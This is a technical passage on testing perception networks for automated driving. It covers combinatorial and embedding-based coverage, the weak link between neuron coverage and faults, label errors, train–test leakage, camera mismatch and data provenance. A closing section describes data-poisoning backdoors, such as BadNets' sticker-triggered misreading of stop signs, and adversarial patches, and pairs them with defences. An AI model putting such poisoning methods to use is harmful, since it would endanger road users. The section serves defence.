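Such gaps matter if a network handles each condition separately but fails when they coincide. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited 7,481 street images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground at different strengths. They then tested three vehicle detectors against a minimum F1 score, which combines missed vehicles and false alarms. When they varied one factor, a detector fell below the minimum at some strength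 in 5 of 15 cases. This happened in 19 of 27 cases with two factors and 19 of 21 with three. Part of the increase is automatic, since each combined test also includes settings where only one factor is present. Still, testing one factor at a time would have shown no failure in two thirds of cases. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* similarly warns that, for pedestrians, an apparent weakness on one attribute may come from location, contrast and occlusion acting together.

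### Designing a dataset with *t*-way coverage

In the example, covering all pairs takes at least 20 scenes, because each of the 20 pairs of weather and road user needs a scene of its own. A well-chosen set needs only a few more. But a set of 24 scenes contains at most 480 of the 962 triples, so more than half are missing.

Software testers accept this trade-off because studies of conventional programs found that one input, or two in combination, caused many of the errors. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method to driving images at Bosch. Their first list had ten attributes for a child crossing at a junction, including time of day, fog, road surface, shadows and contrast with the background. It allowed 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after they added a rule that wet or icy roads always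 have reflections. An open-source tool then searched for small sets of scenes that covered everything required:

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Scenes the tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 321 | 21 |
| Triples | 2,217 | 73 |
| Four-way | 9,866 | 210 |
| Six-way | 60,704 | 1,224 |

The team's eight existing scenes covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and the tool proposed 15 more to cover the rest. Random selection was less efficient. On average, 21 random scenes missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually covered them all. The researchers drew these random scenes from the list. The same number of scenes from real driving would probably cover fewer pairs, because snow and fog are much rarer than clear weather on most roads.

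Attribute lists also grow during development. Gladisch and colleagues described roads and lanes with 15 attributes, which gave 1.8 trillion full combinations, but they needed only 420 scenes to cover all pairs. When they added road friction with four values, they assumed that all the old scenes had normal friction, and they needed 63 new scenes to cover the new pairs. If the old scenes had varied in friction, almost no new ones would have been necessary. Unplanned variety can therefore be useful later, provided someone can still recover the tags.

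The researchers also measured two public datasets. Neither had detailed tags, so they recorded which classes of object appeared in each image and counted how many of the possible combinations of presence and absence occurred for each pair of classes. The training images of Cityscapes, a collection of German and other European street scenes, contained 89.8% of these combinations, and its validation images contained 82.9%. No validation image included a tunnel, so a team using them to choose between networks could not compare how the networks handle tunnels. A larger dataset from Audi contained 96.4% of the combinations. Some of the missing combinations are harmless. For example, the label for the recording car never changes in Cityscapes, so combinations that require a different value cannot occur. The percentages do not measure coverage of weather or light because the researchers counted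 only objects.

The usefulness of a coverage guarantee also depends on how engineers divide the attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests that alter images and text together. If the pedestrian team merges light and occlusion into one attribute with nine values, such as "night, half hidden", then pairwise coverage has to include that value together with "child". The number of pairs rises only from 200 to 239, although covering them takes at least 45 scenes. This is far fewer scenes than covering all 962 triples, which takes at least 80, but the team must already suspect that light and occlusion interact.

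### Giving some combinations more weight

Ordinary *t*-way coverage is satisfied with a single example of each combination. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts ask for more where it matters. Each value gets a weight, and a combination needs as many scenes as the product of the weights of its values. For every combination *c* of *k* attributes, let *N<sub>c</sub>* be the number of scenes that contain it and *w<sub>c</sub>* the number required. Projection coverage is then

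$$\text{Cov}_k=\frac{\sum_c \min(N_c,\,w_c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

If the pedestrian team gives "night" a weight of 3, "child" a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, it needs six (3 × 2) scenes with a child at night. A dataset with only four such scenes gets four of the six points, and extra scenes of adults in daylight cannot make up for the missing two.

Cheng and colleagues built a tool that proposes the scene that would increase coverage most and has a simulator generate it. In their example, with six attributes and equal weights, five existing images and six generated ones covered every possible pair of attribute values. The tool excluded one impossible pair, a car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Covering pairs or triples instead of full combinations reduces the number of cases more as the number of attributes grows. Twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion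 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples.

Newer measures adapt these ideas. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) sets a minimum count for each tag within each category of scenario, and reports that a dataset of motorway traffic had at least ten examples for every tag considered. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulators that generate traffic interactively, includes risk, behaviour and type of failure among its attributes and combines coverage of single values and of pairs into one weighted score. A single score makes test sets easy to compare, but it can be high even when an important pair is missing, so a team also needs a list of the missing values and pairs.

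*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes how to measure coverage in aviation when there are too many combinations of operating conditions to check. Before counting combinations, engineers group related parameters, work out which depend on one another, exclude combinations that cannot occur and divide continuous quantities into ranges. These steps make the count manageable, but each requires engineers to judge what is safe to ignore.

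### Looking for gaps that the list does not name

All these methods depend on attributes that somebody wrote down. An alternative is to compare the scenes themselves. A neural network can convert each scene into a long series of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar scenes should have similar numbers. If φ(*x*) is the embedding of scene *x*, a simple measure of coverage is the share of newly recorded scenes *U* that lie within a distance *r* of some scene in the dataset *D*:

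$$\text{Cov}_r=\frac{\left|\{x\in U:\ \min_{d\in D}\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(d)\rVert\le r\}\right|}{|U|}$$

Scenes beyond that distance are candidates for the next round of labelling. They might include a fallen tree or a street fair, even if neither is on the list.

*AXE* (2026), a report on an entry to a driving competition, describes this kind of selection. The team began with rule-based classes but found them too coarse. It then looked for clips whose embeddings were far from the existing training data and, among those, preferred clips close to known failures. This second step matters because a clip may be unusual for reasons that don't affect how a car should drive, such as a strange shopfront.

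The distance is useful only if the embedding separates scenes that differ in ways that matter for driving. *TraVEL* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on driving videos and found that its embeddings mixed together clips with different patterns of speeding up and slowing down. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that a network built for driving also sometimes produced similar features for scenes that looked alike but had different driving conditions. Additional training with object detection and labelled image regions made the features reflect driving conditions more closely. Without such training, an embedding could place an empty street and the same street with a braking car ahead so close together that they would count as near duplicates.

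*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) turns each traffic scene into a graph, in which points stand for vehicles and links for relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction", and then searches the graphs for typical patterns. One pattern, in which a vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction, occurred in real recordings from the Argoverse dataset but was almost completely missing from the simulated traffic. Counts of weather, light and vehicle types could not have revealed this gap, because they don't record how vehicles relate to one another.

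Vision-language models, which process images together with text, can name what a scene contains. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses them to tag road geometry, lane markings, surface conditions and traffic control devices without training them for the task. When a team adds "worn lane markings" to its list of attributes, it can tag its old recordings automatically instead of sending them all back to annotators. A model that only chooses from a fixed list will miss whatever the list's writers left out, but a team could also ask it for open-ended descriptions and look for recurring words that match no attribute. Embeddings can pick out unfamiliar scenes, and a vision-language model can then suggest what makes them unfamiliar.

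Both methods can only find scenes that someone recorded. If no car has ever filmed a wheelchair user in fog, neither can detect that the scene is missing, but a written list that includes "wheelchair user" and "fog" reveals the gap immediately.

### Neuron coverage

Another line of research measures what a test set does inside the network. It takes its inspiration from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. A network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. For a test set *T* and a set of neurons *N*,

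$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a dataset activates, is appealing because nobody has to list conditions or tag scenes. *DeepXplore* reported that 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, and proposed creating further tests to activate the rest.

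Neuron coverage depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) show a tiny network whose coverage drops from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. To find out whether higher coverage leads to better tests, they generated 2,095 test sets by making small changes to images, chosen to cause errors and to activate more neurons. Two of their eight networks estimated steering angles from road images. Of 64 comparisons, only two showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and how often the changes caused errors, and 33 showed a negative link. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons.

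This experiment used deliberately altered images, which a car does not normally encounter, so it cannot by itself show whether the result holds for ordinary driving. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested five networks using natural images from four datasets. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, since errors with the same cause reveal only one weakness. Neuron coverage and its variants did not correlate with the number of faults a test set revealed.

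The variety of the images did track faults. The researchers obtained features for each image from a standard network and arranged them as the rows of a matrix *V*. Their best measure, geometric diversity, is the determinant of *VV*<sup>T</sup>, which equals the squared volume that the feature vectors span. It is 1 for two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), 0.36 for two with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for two identical images. A team can calculate it before labelling the images or running the network it wants to test. The experiments used standard image classification sets, so the advantage has yet to be shown for driving scenes.

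The comparison with code fails for at least two reasons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that code coverage assumes inputs that run the same code tend to fail or succeed together, which does not hold for networks. Cheng and colleagues add that a tester can read the purpose of a line of code, but engineers do not assign meanings to neurons. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the early successes mainly to the search for error-causing inputs rather than to coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similarly sceptical conclusion about whether coverage indicates robustness.

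Later criteria have not fully solved the problem. Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary, and how they vary together, without a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 and −10 for two inputs, the variance is 100, but adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered the coverage of the same test set by up to 10.42%.

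Two results are more favourable. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found, though only on small image collections, that test sets had a higher share of failures when they covered more of a network's critical pathways, the chains of neurons important to its decisions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that tests guided by coverage find fewer defects than tests guided by the network's gradients, which are also used to train it. But retraining on the gradient-guided tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. Coverage-guided tests can therefore expose some additional weaknesses, even though a high neuron coverage score is no evidence that a test set is thorough.

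### Why full coverage of a list is weaker than it sounds

A dataset can cover 100% of the attributes a team listed and still miss ones the team didn't think of. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that help expose such omissions: the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the recorded driving that the scenario categories cover. If the first is 100% and the second is 90%, one tenth of the driving fits no category, and the team should examine it. This check cannot detect situations absent from the recordings. To account for those, the team needs something like the Good–Turing estimate of unseen types.

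Tagging errors matter most where data are scarcest. Suppose the pedestrian dataset contains 10,000 scenes of half-hidden adults at night and none of half-hidden children. If an automatic tagger mistakes the adults for children in 1% of those scenes, the table will show about 100 scenes of half-hidden children at night, all of them mislabeled. Annotators can catch this by checking a few scenes from each rare combination, which a random check of the whole dataset would seldom include.

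Even a correct ODD tag, such as "night", covers many different scenes. A detector may find a child half-hidden behind a parked van under a street lamp but miss one half-hidden behind a hedge on an unlit road. A minimum of ten scenes per combination of tags helps only if the ten are separate encounters, not neighbouring frames from one video. Teams can also use embeddings to check for variety within each combination. The number of examples needed to support a claim about failure rates is a separate statistical question.

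Finally, combinations differ greatly in risk, and an unweighted percentage counts a missing "snow and roundabout" the same as a missing "night and child". Cheng and colleagues' weights allow a team to correct this, but the right weights depend partly on the network. Of the three detectors Li and colleagues tested, YOLO11s had the highest score in clear conditions. With fog at half strength and the strongest darkening, however, it scored 0.643 and was the only one to miss the required 0.65. When the researchers used one detector's results to predict where another would fall short, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used a detector's own results.

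A team can use earlier test results to choose what to test next, instead of covering every combination of conditions equally. Li and colleagues chose each new weather setting by how much they expected it to reduce uncertainty about where the detector would fail. For combinations of three factors, they needed on average about 69 of the 729 possible settings to locate the failure boundary accurately. Bernhard likewise used earlier results to choose the next simulated scenes in a pedestrian test with 8,102 pairs of values. However, a retrained network may fail elsewhere, so the team has to repeat part of the search, while a broad set of scenes remains useful for every version.

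### Even coverage or road frequencies?

Gladisch and colleagues say they care about each individual test, not an average. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to test a network, because every network makes some mistakes and only their frequency is informative. In Wiesbrock's example, two testers report 94% and 86% accuracy for the same classifier because their test sets contain different proportions of cats and dogs. A pedestrian detector's miss rate similarly depends on the share of night scenes in the test set.

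Wiesbrock is right about overall failure rates, but sets chosen for coverage are still useful for their purpose, which is finding weaknesses. Suppose one in 10,000 encounters with a road user involves a half-hidden child at night. A random sample of 21,600 encounters would contain about two of these, and would have a 12% chance of containing none. A set of the same size with ten scenes for each of the 2,160 full combinations would contain 480. If the detector misses half of these children, the problem will be obvious in the set chosen for coverage but almost certainly not in the random sample.

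A team can get an overall estimate from an even set by reweighting. If combination *c* makes up a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of encounters on the road and the detector misses a share *m<sub>c</sub>* of its test cases, the estimated overall miss rate is

$$\hat m=\sum_c p_c\,m_c$$

This requires test cases for every combination with a non-negligible share. A set that covers only pairs leaves most full combinations empty, so the team would have to merge them into larger groups and assume that the scenes in each group represent it fairly. The team also needs the shares *p<sub>c</sub>*, which it can estimate by tagging scenes from ordinary driving, without drawing boxes around every person. Where there is too little driving for that, Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the list. Experts give the frequency of each attribute and describe how the attributes depend on one another, such as snow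 being more likely in winter. An algorithm then calculates the frequencies of the combinations from this input, so their accuracy depends on what the experts provide.

European aviation regulators plan to ask for both properties. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks first whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions and then whether all required combinations are present. The order matters because adding data to correct the distribution changes which combinations the dataset contains, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. Adding rare combinations afterwards can then distort the distribution. An autonomous-driving team can avoid repeating these corrections by keeping two test sets, one drawn at random from the intended service and one built to cover the required combinations.

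Training data need not follow either pattern. Zheng and colleagues reduced errors by adding examples of the types their network handled badly, which need not be the rarest types on the road or those with the fewest examples in a table. For training, a coverage count is most useful as a warning that some condition has few or no examples. Test results on the even set can then help the team decide which of those conditions to record next.

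## Wrong labels, leaked test data and mismatched sensors

A scene with a child at night counts in a coverage table even if nobody drew a box around the child, a nearly identical frame is in the test set, or the camera that filmed it differs from the one on the vehicle. Like gaps in coverage, these defects tend to affect the training and test sets alike, so a network can learn the wrong behaviour and still score well.

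### Objects that nobody labelled

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image collections, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Annotators marked every possible object with a point over three rounds, starting each round from the existing marks. Other people then drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people chose a class for each one. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or in dense groups.

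Many of these omissions were deliberate. KITTI's creators marked some image areas as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Among objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class annotators largely agreed on, missing objects equalled only 2.4% of the original labels, while misplaced boxes were more common, at 5.5%. But unless the training software skips the "don't care" areas, a network learns to treat the objects in them as background, just as it would if they had been left unlabelled by mistake.

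The researchers then tested detectors against both sets of labels. They report average precision, a score out of 100 that takes account of missed objects, false alarms and the placement of boxes:

| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
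| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

The first three detectors had trained on the original labels. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had not trained on KITTI's. It ranked last on KITTI's original labels and first on the new ones, probably because some of its "false alarms" were real objects missing from the original labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings changed little overall, but on KITTI the original test gave an advantage to detectors that had learned how objects in that dataset had been labelled.

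Missing objects alone cannot explain the whole drop. Even if RT-DETR-L found none of the additional 60%, its score would fall only to roughly 78.5 / 1.6 = 49. Redrawn boxes and different class rules probably account for much of the rest. The comparison changed only the test labels, so it does not measure how much training on the new ones would improve a detector.

### Random and systematic errors

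Suppose a network estimates how far along the road another car is. The true position is *y*, and the label is

$$\tilde y=y+b+\varepsilon$$

where *b* is a systematic error and ε is a random one with an average of zero and variance σ². If the loss is the squared difference, the best output is the average label for that input, which is *y* + *b*. With enough examples the random part averages out, although a large network may memorise some of it. The systematic part remains however many examples the team adds.

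If the test set has the same flaw, a network that has learned the shift scores better than one that gives the true position. Measured against the labels, the first has a mean squared error of σ² and the second *b*² + σ². If the shift *b* is 1 metre and the random label error σ is 0.3 metres, the root-mean-square error is 0.3 metres for the wrong network and 1.04 metres for the correct one.

Missing labels have a similar effect. If annotators miss 30% of pedestrians at random, the probability that a network estimates for a clearly visible pedestrian tends towards 70%, which is still above a detection threshold of 50%. If they miss 60% of pedestrians in dark clothes at night, the estimate for such a person tends towards 40%, and the network doesn't report a detection.

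Box annotations in lidar datasets contain a systematic position error. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at motorway speed moves about 3 metres. Annotators fit a box to the recorded points, but the dataset assigns all boxes in a scan to a single moment. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) used a model of each vehicle's motion to calculate where the points would have been at that moment, and moved the boxes to fit. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, it found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed and was no smaller for nearby vehicles.

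The direction of the error also differed. Boxes tended to be too far forward in the Argoverse 2 dataset and too far back in MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from lorries. A team that merged the two would have more examples but would train its network on contradictory rules, and a count of scenes would not show the problem.

To see how much such errors matter for test scores, the researchers added random errors of similar size to Argoverse 2's validation labels and retested a published detector. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop about twice as large as its lead over an earlier detector, which scored 28.2. The experiment shows how sensitive the benchmark is to random label errors that the detector had not trained on. A systematic shift in both the training and test labels might hardly lower the score, even though the vehicle would misjudge where other cars are.

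### Labels produced by other networks

Labelling by hand is expensive, so companies increasingly let a large network propose labels and have people check them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this as a loop in which engineers send suspected errors from vehicles in use back for relabelling, then retrain and re-release the network. The loop can correct errors that somebody notices, but unnoticed errors pass from the labelling network (the "teacher") to the driving network (the "student").

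A model that labels training data tends to fail on the same kinds of object each time, so its errors are unlikely to be random. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) used a vision-language model to label driving images and warns that such models can detect objects that are not there or place boxes inaccurately, especially in unusual cases. To reduce the effect of these errors, it trains two student networks together and uses the loss on each object to filter out labels that are probably wrong. But a rare object with a correct label can also produce a high loss, so such a filter may discard some of the rare examples that are most needed for training.

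Automatic labelling can also spread the biases of human annotators. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a method that copies existing labels to similar-looking objects. The method helped to find label errors in Cityscapes, where the original labels were mostly complete. It did worst on KITTI because it reproduced the bias of the original labels, which differed most from the corrected ones.

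Human checking is only a partial safeguard. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, the annotators tended to agree with it. Proposing a class for a kitchen object raised that class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. They saw no such effect on KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart. A team should therefore measure the effect on its own classes by having annotators label some objects without a proposal.

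### Searching for label errors

Rechecking every label takes as much work as labelling, so most search methods compare the labels with a detector's output and send the disagreements to a person. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of this kind, called Fixy. It links a detector's boxes across time into tracks and picks out those without any human label. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class, and uses this to rank the unlabelled tracks. A steady track with the size and speed of a lorry goes to the top of the list, while one whose box changes size from frame to frame goes to the bottom because it is more likely to be the detector's mistake.

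The team applied Fixy to a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft and to a private one, both labelled by commercial suppliers. Fixy found label errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft validation scenes. In the Lyft data, 69% of its ten highest-ranked suggestions per scene were real errors, compared with 39% for hand-written rules ranked by detector confidence. The researchers also searched one 15-second private scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the supplier had missed completely, 18 of which Fixy had found. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the recording car that had been visible for less than a second and that both the supplier and the company's own auditors had overlooked.

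Penquitt and colleagues later used their new labels to test three published methods for finding label errors, all of which had done well on artificial errors. On all four datasets, all three did worse than simply ranking unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. Even this ranking found only 44% of the errors in Cityscapes, and 72% of its suggestions were wrong. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a network trained on simulated errors outperformed earlier methods on real errors as well as simulated ones, but Penquitt and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

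Another way to find missing labels is to check whether the detector's output is stable. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) compares a teacher model's output on several altered versions of each training image. If a box keeps appearing where there is no label, the annotator probably missed an object. All of these methods still depend on the model detecting the object, so they cannot flag a dark figure that both the annotator and the detector missed. Video can help, because a pedestrian who is invisible at 60 metres may be obvious two seconds later, and an annotator can then trace them back through the earlier frames.

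### Neighbouring frames in both sets

A car waiting at a red light records hundreds of nearly identical images. If a team assigns images to the training and test sets at random, many test images will have a near copy in the training set. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect using Cirrus, a dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places. They trained a detector on five sequences and tested it on the other two. Then they copied a growing share of the test images into the training set, replacing the same number of training images each time, and repeated the procedure on KITTI:

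| Share of test images copied into the training set | Score on Cirrus | Score on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.486 | 0.852 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.856 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.889 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.921 |

On Cirrus, copying 10% of the test images into the training set raised the score by more than a fifth. On KITTI it made almost no difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the training and test sets already overlapped. That inference is not certain, because KITTI's score of 0.852 left less room for improvement than Cirrus's 0.486. More direct evidence comes from perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for images that look alike. Cirrus had 47 pairs of training and test images with similar codes. KITTI had about 27,000, including 851 pairs with identical codes.

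The overlap came from how the researchers split the data. KITTI's official test images have no public labels, so they used the first 5,231 images of the training folder for training and the other 2,250 for testing. Other teams that split the folder by image number could repeat the mistake. Keeping each recording in one set avoids it, and a check with perceptual hashes before training can show whether the separation worked. Even within a single set, similar frames provide less independent evidence about failure rates than the same number of unrelated frames would.

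### The same streets in both sets

Keeping each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set does not prevent leakage in every task. In online mapping, a network draws lane markings, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. If the training set contains another recording of a street in the test set, the network can recognise the street and reproduce the map it memorised.

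*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose creators had kept recordings separate but not locations. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2 the share was 41.9%. The researchers divided both datasets again so that training and test data came from different areas of the same cities, with similar mixtures of neighbourhoods, which reduced these shares to 1.1% and zero. They also tried a harder division that kept whole cities or districts apart. The scores of MapTRv2, one of the best mapping networks, fell as follows:

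| Dataset | Original division | Separate areas | Separate cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Two further observations point to memorisation rather than harder test areas. Under the original division, a network correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. The researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original division but by at most 0.7 when the training and test areas were separate. A team using the original division would have concluded that more frames made the network much better at mapping.

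The leak also affected design decisions. Training the network to estimate depth as an additional task had seemed clearly helpful on nuScenes, but the benefit almost disappeared when the training and test data came from separate areas. The ranking of the main methods stayed largely the same.

How strictly a team should separate training and test locations depends on what it wants to claim. A robotaxi service that stays in one district passes the same buildings every day, so a network that has memorized them may do well there. In that case, the original split, with locations shared between training and test data, is a reasonable test until roadworks move the lanes. It is weak evidence of how the network would perform in another district.

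### Using one test set too often

A test set can also leak without sharing any image with the training set. Each time engineers look at the test score and keep the better version of a network, they select partly for real improvement and partly for luck on those particular images. Suppose *k* versions of a detector all have the same true miss rate *m*, and the team reports the best result on *n* pedestrians. If the results are independent, the expected value is about

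$$m-c_k\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.5 for 100. With a true miss rate of 10% and 1,000 pedestrians, the best of 100 versions appears to miss only 7.6%. In practice, versions of one network tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller. A test set with many similar frames makes it larger.

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at a carmaker about how leaks arise. All those who prepared data or trained networks had encountered leakage, either in industry or in their own earlier projects. Several blamed random splitting, and one blamed splitting the data repeatedly, because every image then ends up influencing a decision. Another team had leaked data on purpose in a pilot study because it had too little data. Engineers usually became suspicious when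 a result was too good, for instance on a type of scene with few training examples. They said they had caught the industrial cases long before production, but interviews can only cover leaks that somebody noticed.

The engineers recommended grouping images by time, location and similarity before splitting them, and keeping a fixed evaluation set from places absent from the training data. A fixed set prevents accidental mixing, but engineers can still tune to it. To prevent that, a team needs another set that it uses only for release decisions and replaces after a few uses. The study also found that system designers and verification engineers tended to think of leakage in terms of whether the scenarios were representative, rather than whether the training and test data overlapped. A verification engineer could therefore approve a test set with excellent coverage of the ODD without asking where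 its images came from.

### A different camera from the one in the data

Carmakers want to reuse recordings across vehicles, but a camera on a small car sees the road from a lower position than one on an SUV. On a flat road, a camera at height *h* sees a point on the ground at distance *d* a certain number of pixels below the horizon, in proportion to *h*/*d*. A network trained with cameras at one height can absorb that height into its parameters. Judging by this cue alone, it would estimate

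$$\hat d=d\,\frac{h_{\text{train}}}{h_{\text{new}}}$$

If the training cameras were 1.6 metres above the road and the new camera is at 1.1 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away appears to be at 29 metres. Other cues, such as the pedestrian's apparent size, would reduce the error.

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of camera placement in a simulator. They recorded the same 850 scenes with two sets of six cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, where the cameras were closer together and 50 centimetres lower. Traffic, weather and lenses were identical. Detectors trained on one set of cameras were generally less accurate on the other, and the size of the drop depended on the network's design. BEVFormer, which uses the known camera positions to look up points around the vehicle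 in each image, was among the most robust.

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 14 camera layouts, including those of a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy lorry. They measured the distance between two layouts by pairing each camera in one with its closest counterpart in the other, then combining the differences in position, direction and field of view with a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras. This distance correlated strongly with the change in accuracy. A carmaker could use it to decide which existing recordings suit a new vehicle before collecting more. The two studies differ on architecture, since Bader and colleagues expect designs like BEVFormer to be more sensitive to a new layout.

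Embacher and colleagues avoided recording everything again by building a 3D model of each scene from the SUV images and rendering it from the lower viewpoint. Training on the converted images improved all the detectors they tested. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tries to avoid any new training data. It gives an end-to-end planner the estimated 3D position of what each part of the image shows, so that the planner relies less on where things appear in the image.

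Both simulator studies changed only the geometry. A new image sensor can also alter noise, colour and the response to headlights. Compression can cause a mismatch too. Abbaspour and colleagues note that teams compress camera and lidar recordings to save storage, and lossy compression tends to remove faint texture first, which may be almost all that an image shows of a distant pedestrian at night. If the network trains on compressed files but receives uncompressed images in the vehicle, a test on compressed files cannot show how the difference affects it. Running the network on both versions of the same recordings would measure the effect.

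Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors as another cause of distribution shift. A scratched or clouded lens scatters light, so oncoming headlights may wash out more of the image. A development fleet with new cameras records few such images, which is a reason to include recordings from vehicles with several years of wear in the test data.

### Lost provenance and deliberate tampering

Correcting any of these defects requires provenance, a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. A team needs each image's location to keep training and test streets separate, the camera's model and position to find images that no longer match the vehicle, and the version of the labelling instructions to tell which bounding boxes follow an old rule. Babu and colleagues report that some teams log their training experiments thoroughly but keep poor records of the data behind them.

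Poor records also make it easier to tamper with the data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the network learns a harmful behaviour. The attack may lower overall accuracy or create a backdoor, which makes the network fail only when a particular trigger is present. Attackers can reach a driving dataset by several routes, including outside labelling companies, public datasets, pretrained networks and recordings from customers' cars.

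Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated a backdoor in a traffic sign detector in *BadNets* (2017). After training on altered data, the detector recognised ordinary signs about as well as before, but it mistook stop signs with a small sticker for speed limit signs. A normal test set would not have revealed the backdoor because it contained no such stickers. They tested only a sign detector, whereas a complete vehicle may also have a map that shows the stop sign. An end-to-end system without such an independent source would have less protection.

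A cryptographic checksum changes if anyone alters the file, so a team can use checksums to detect tampering with stored recordings and labels, provided that an attacker cannot replace the checksums too. Checksums cannot detect a wrong label that an annotator entered before the file was stored. To guard against such labels, the team can have a sample of each supplier's work labelled independently, limit how much of any class comes from one source, and compare networks trained with and without that source. Having different people control the training and test sets makes it harder for one attacker to alter both.

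None of these controls helps against a manipulated object that exploits a weakness in a network trained on clean data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a patch designed to make a detector miss a stop sign. Because the attacker never touches the dataset, developers have to defend against such attacks by training the network to resist these patterns or by checking the camera's output against other sensors.

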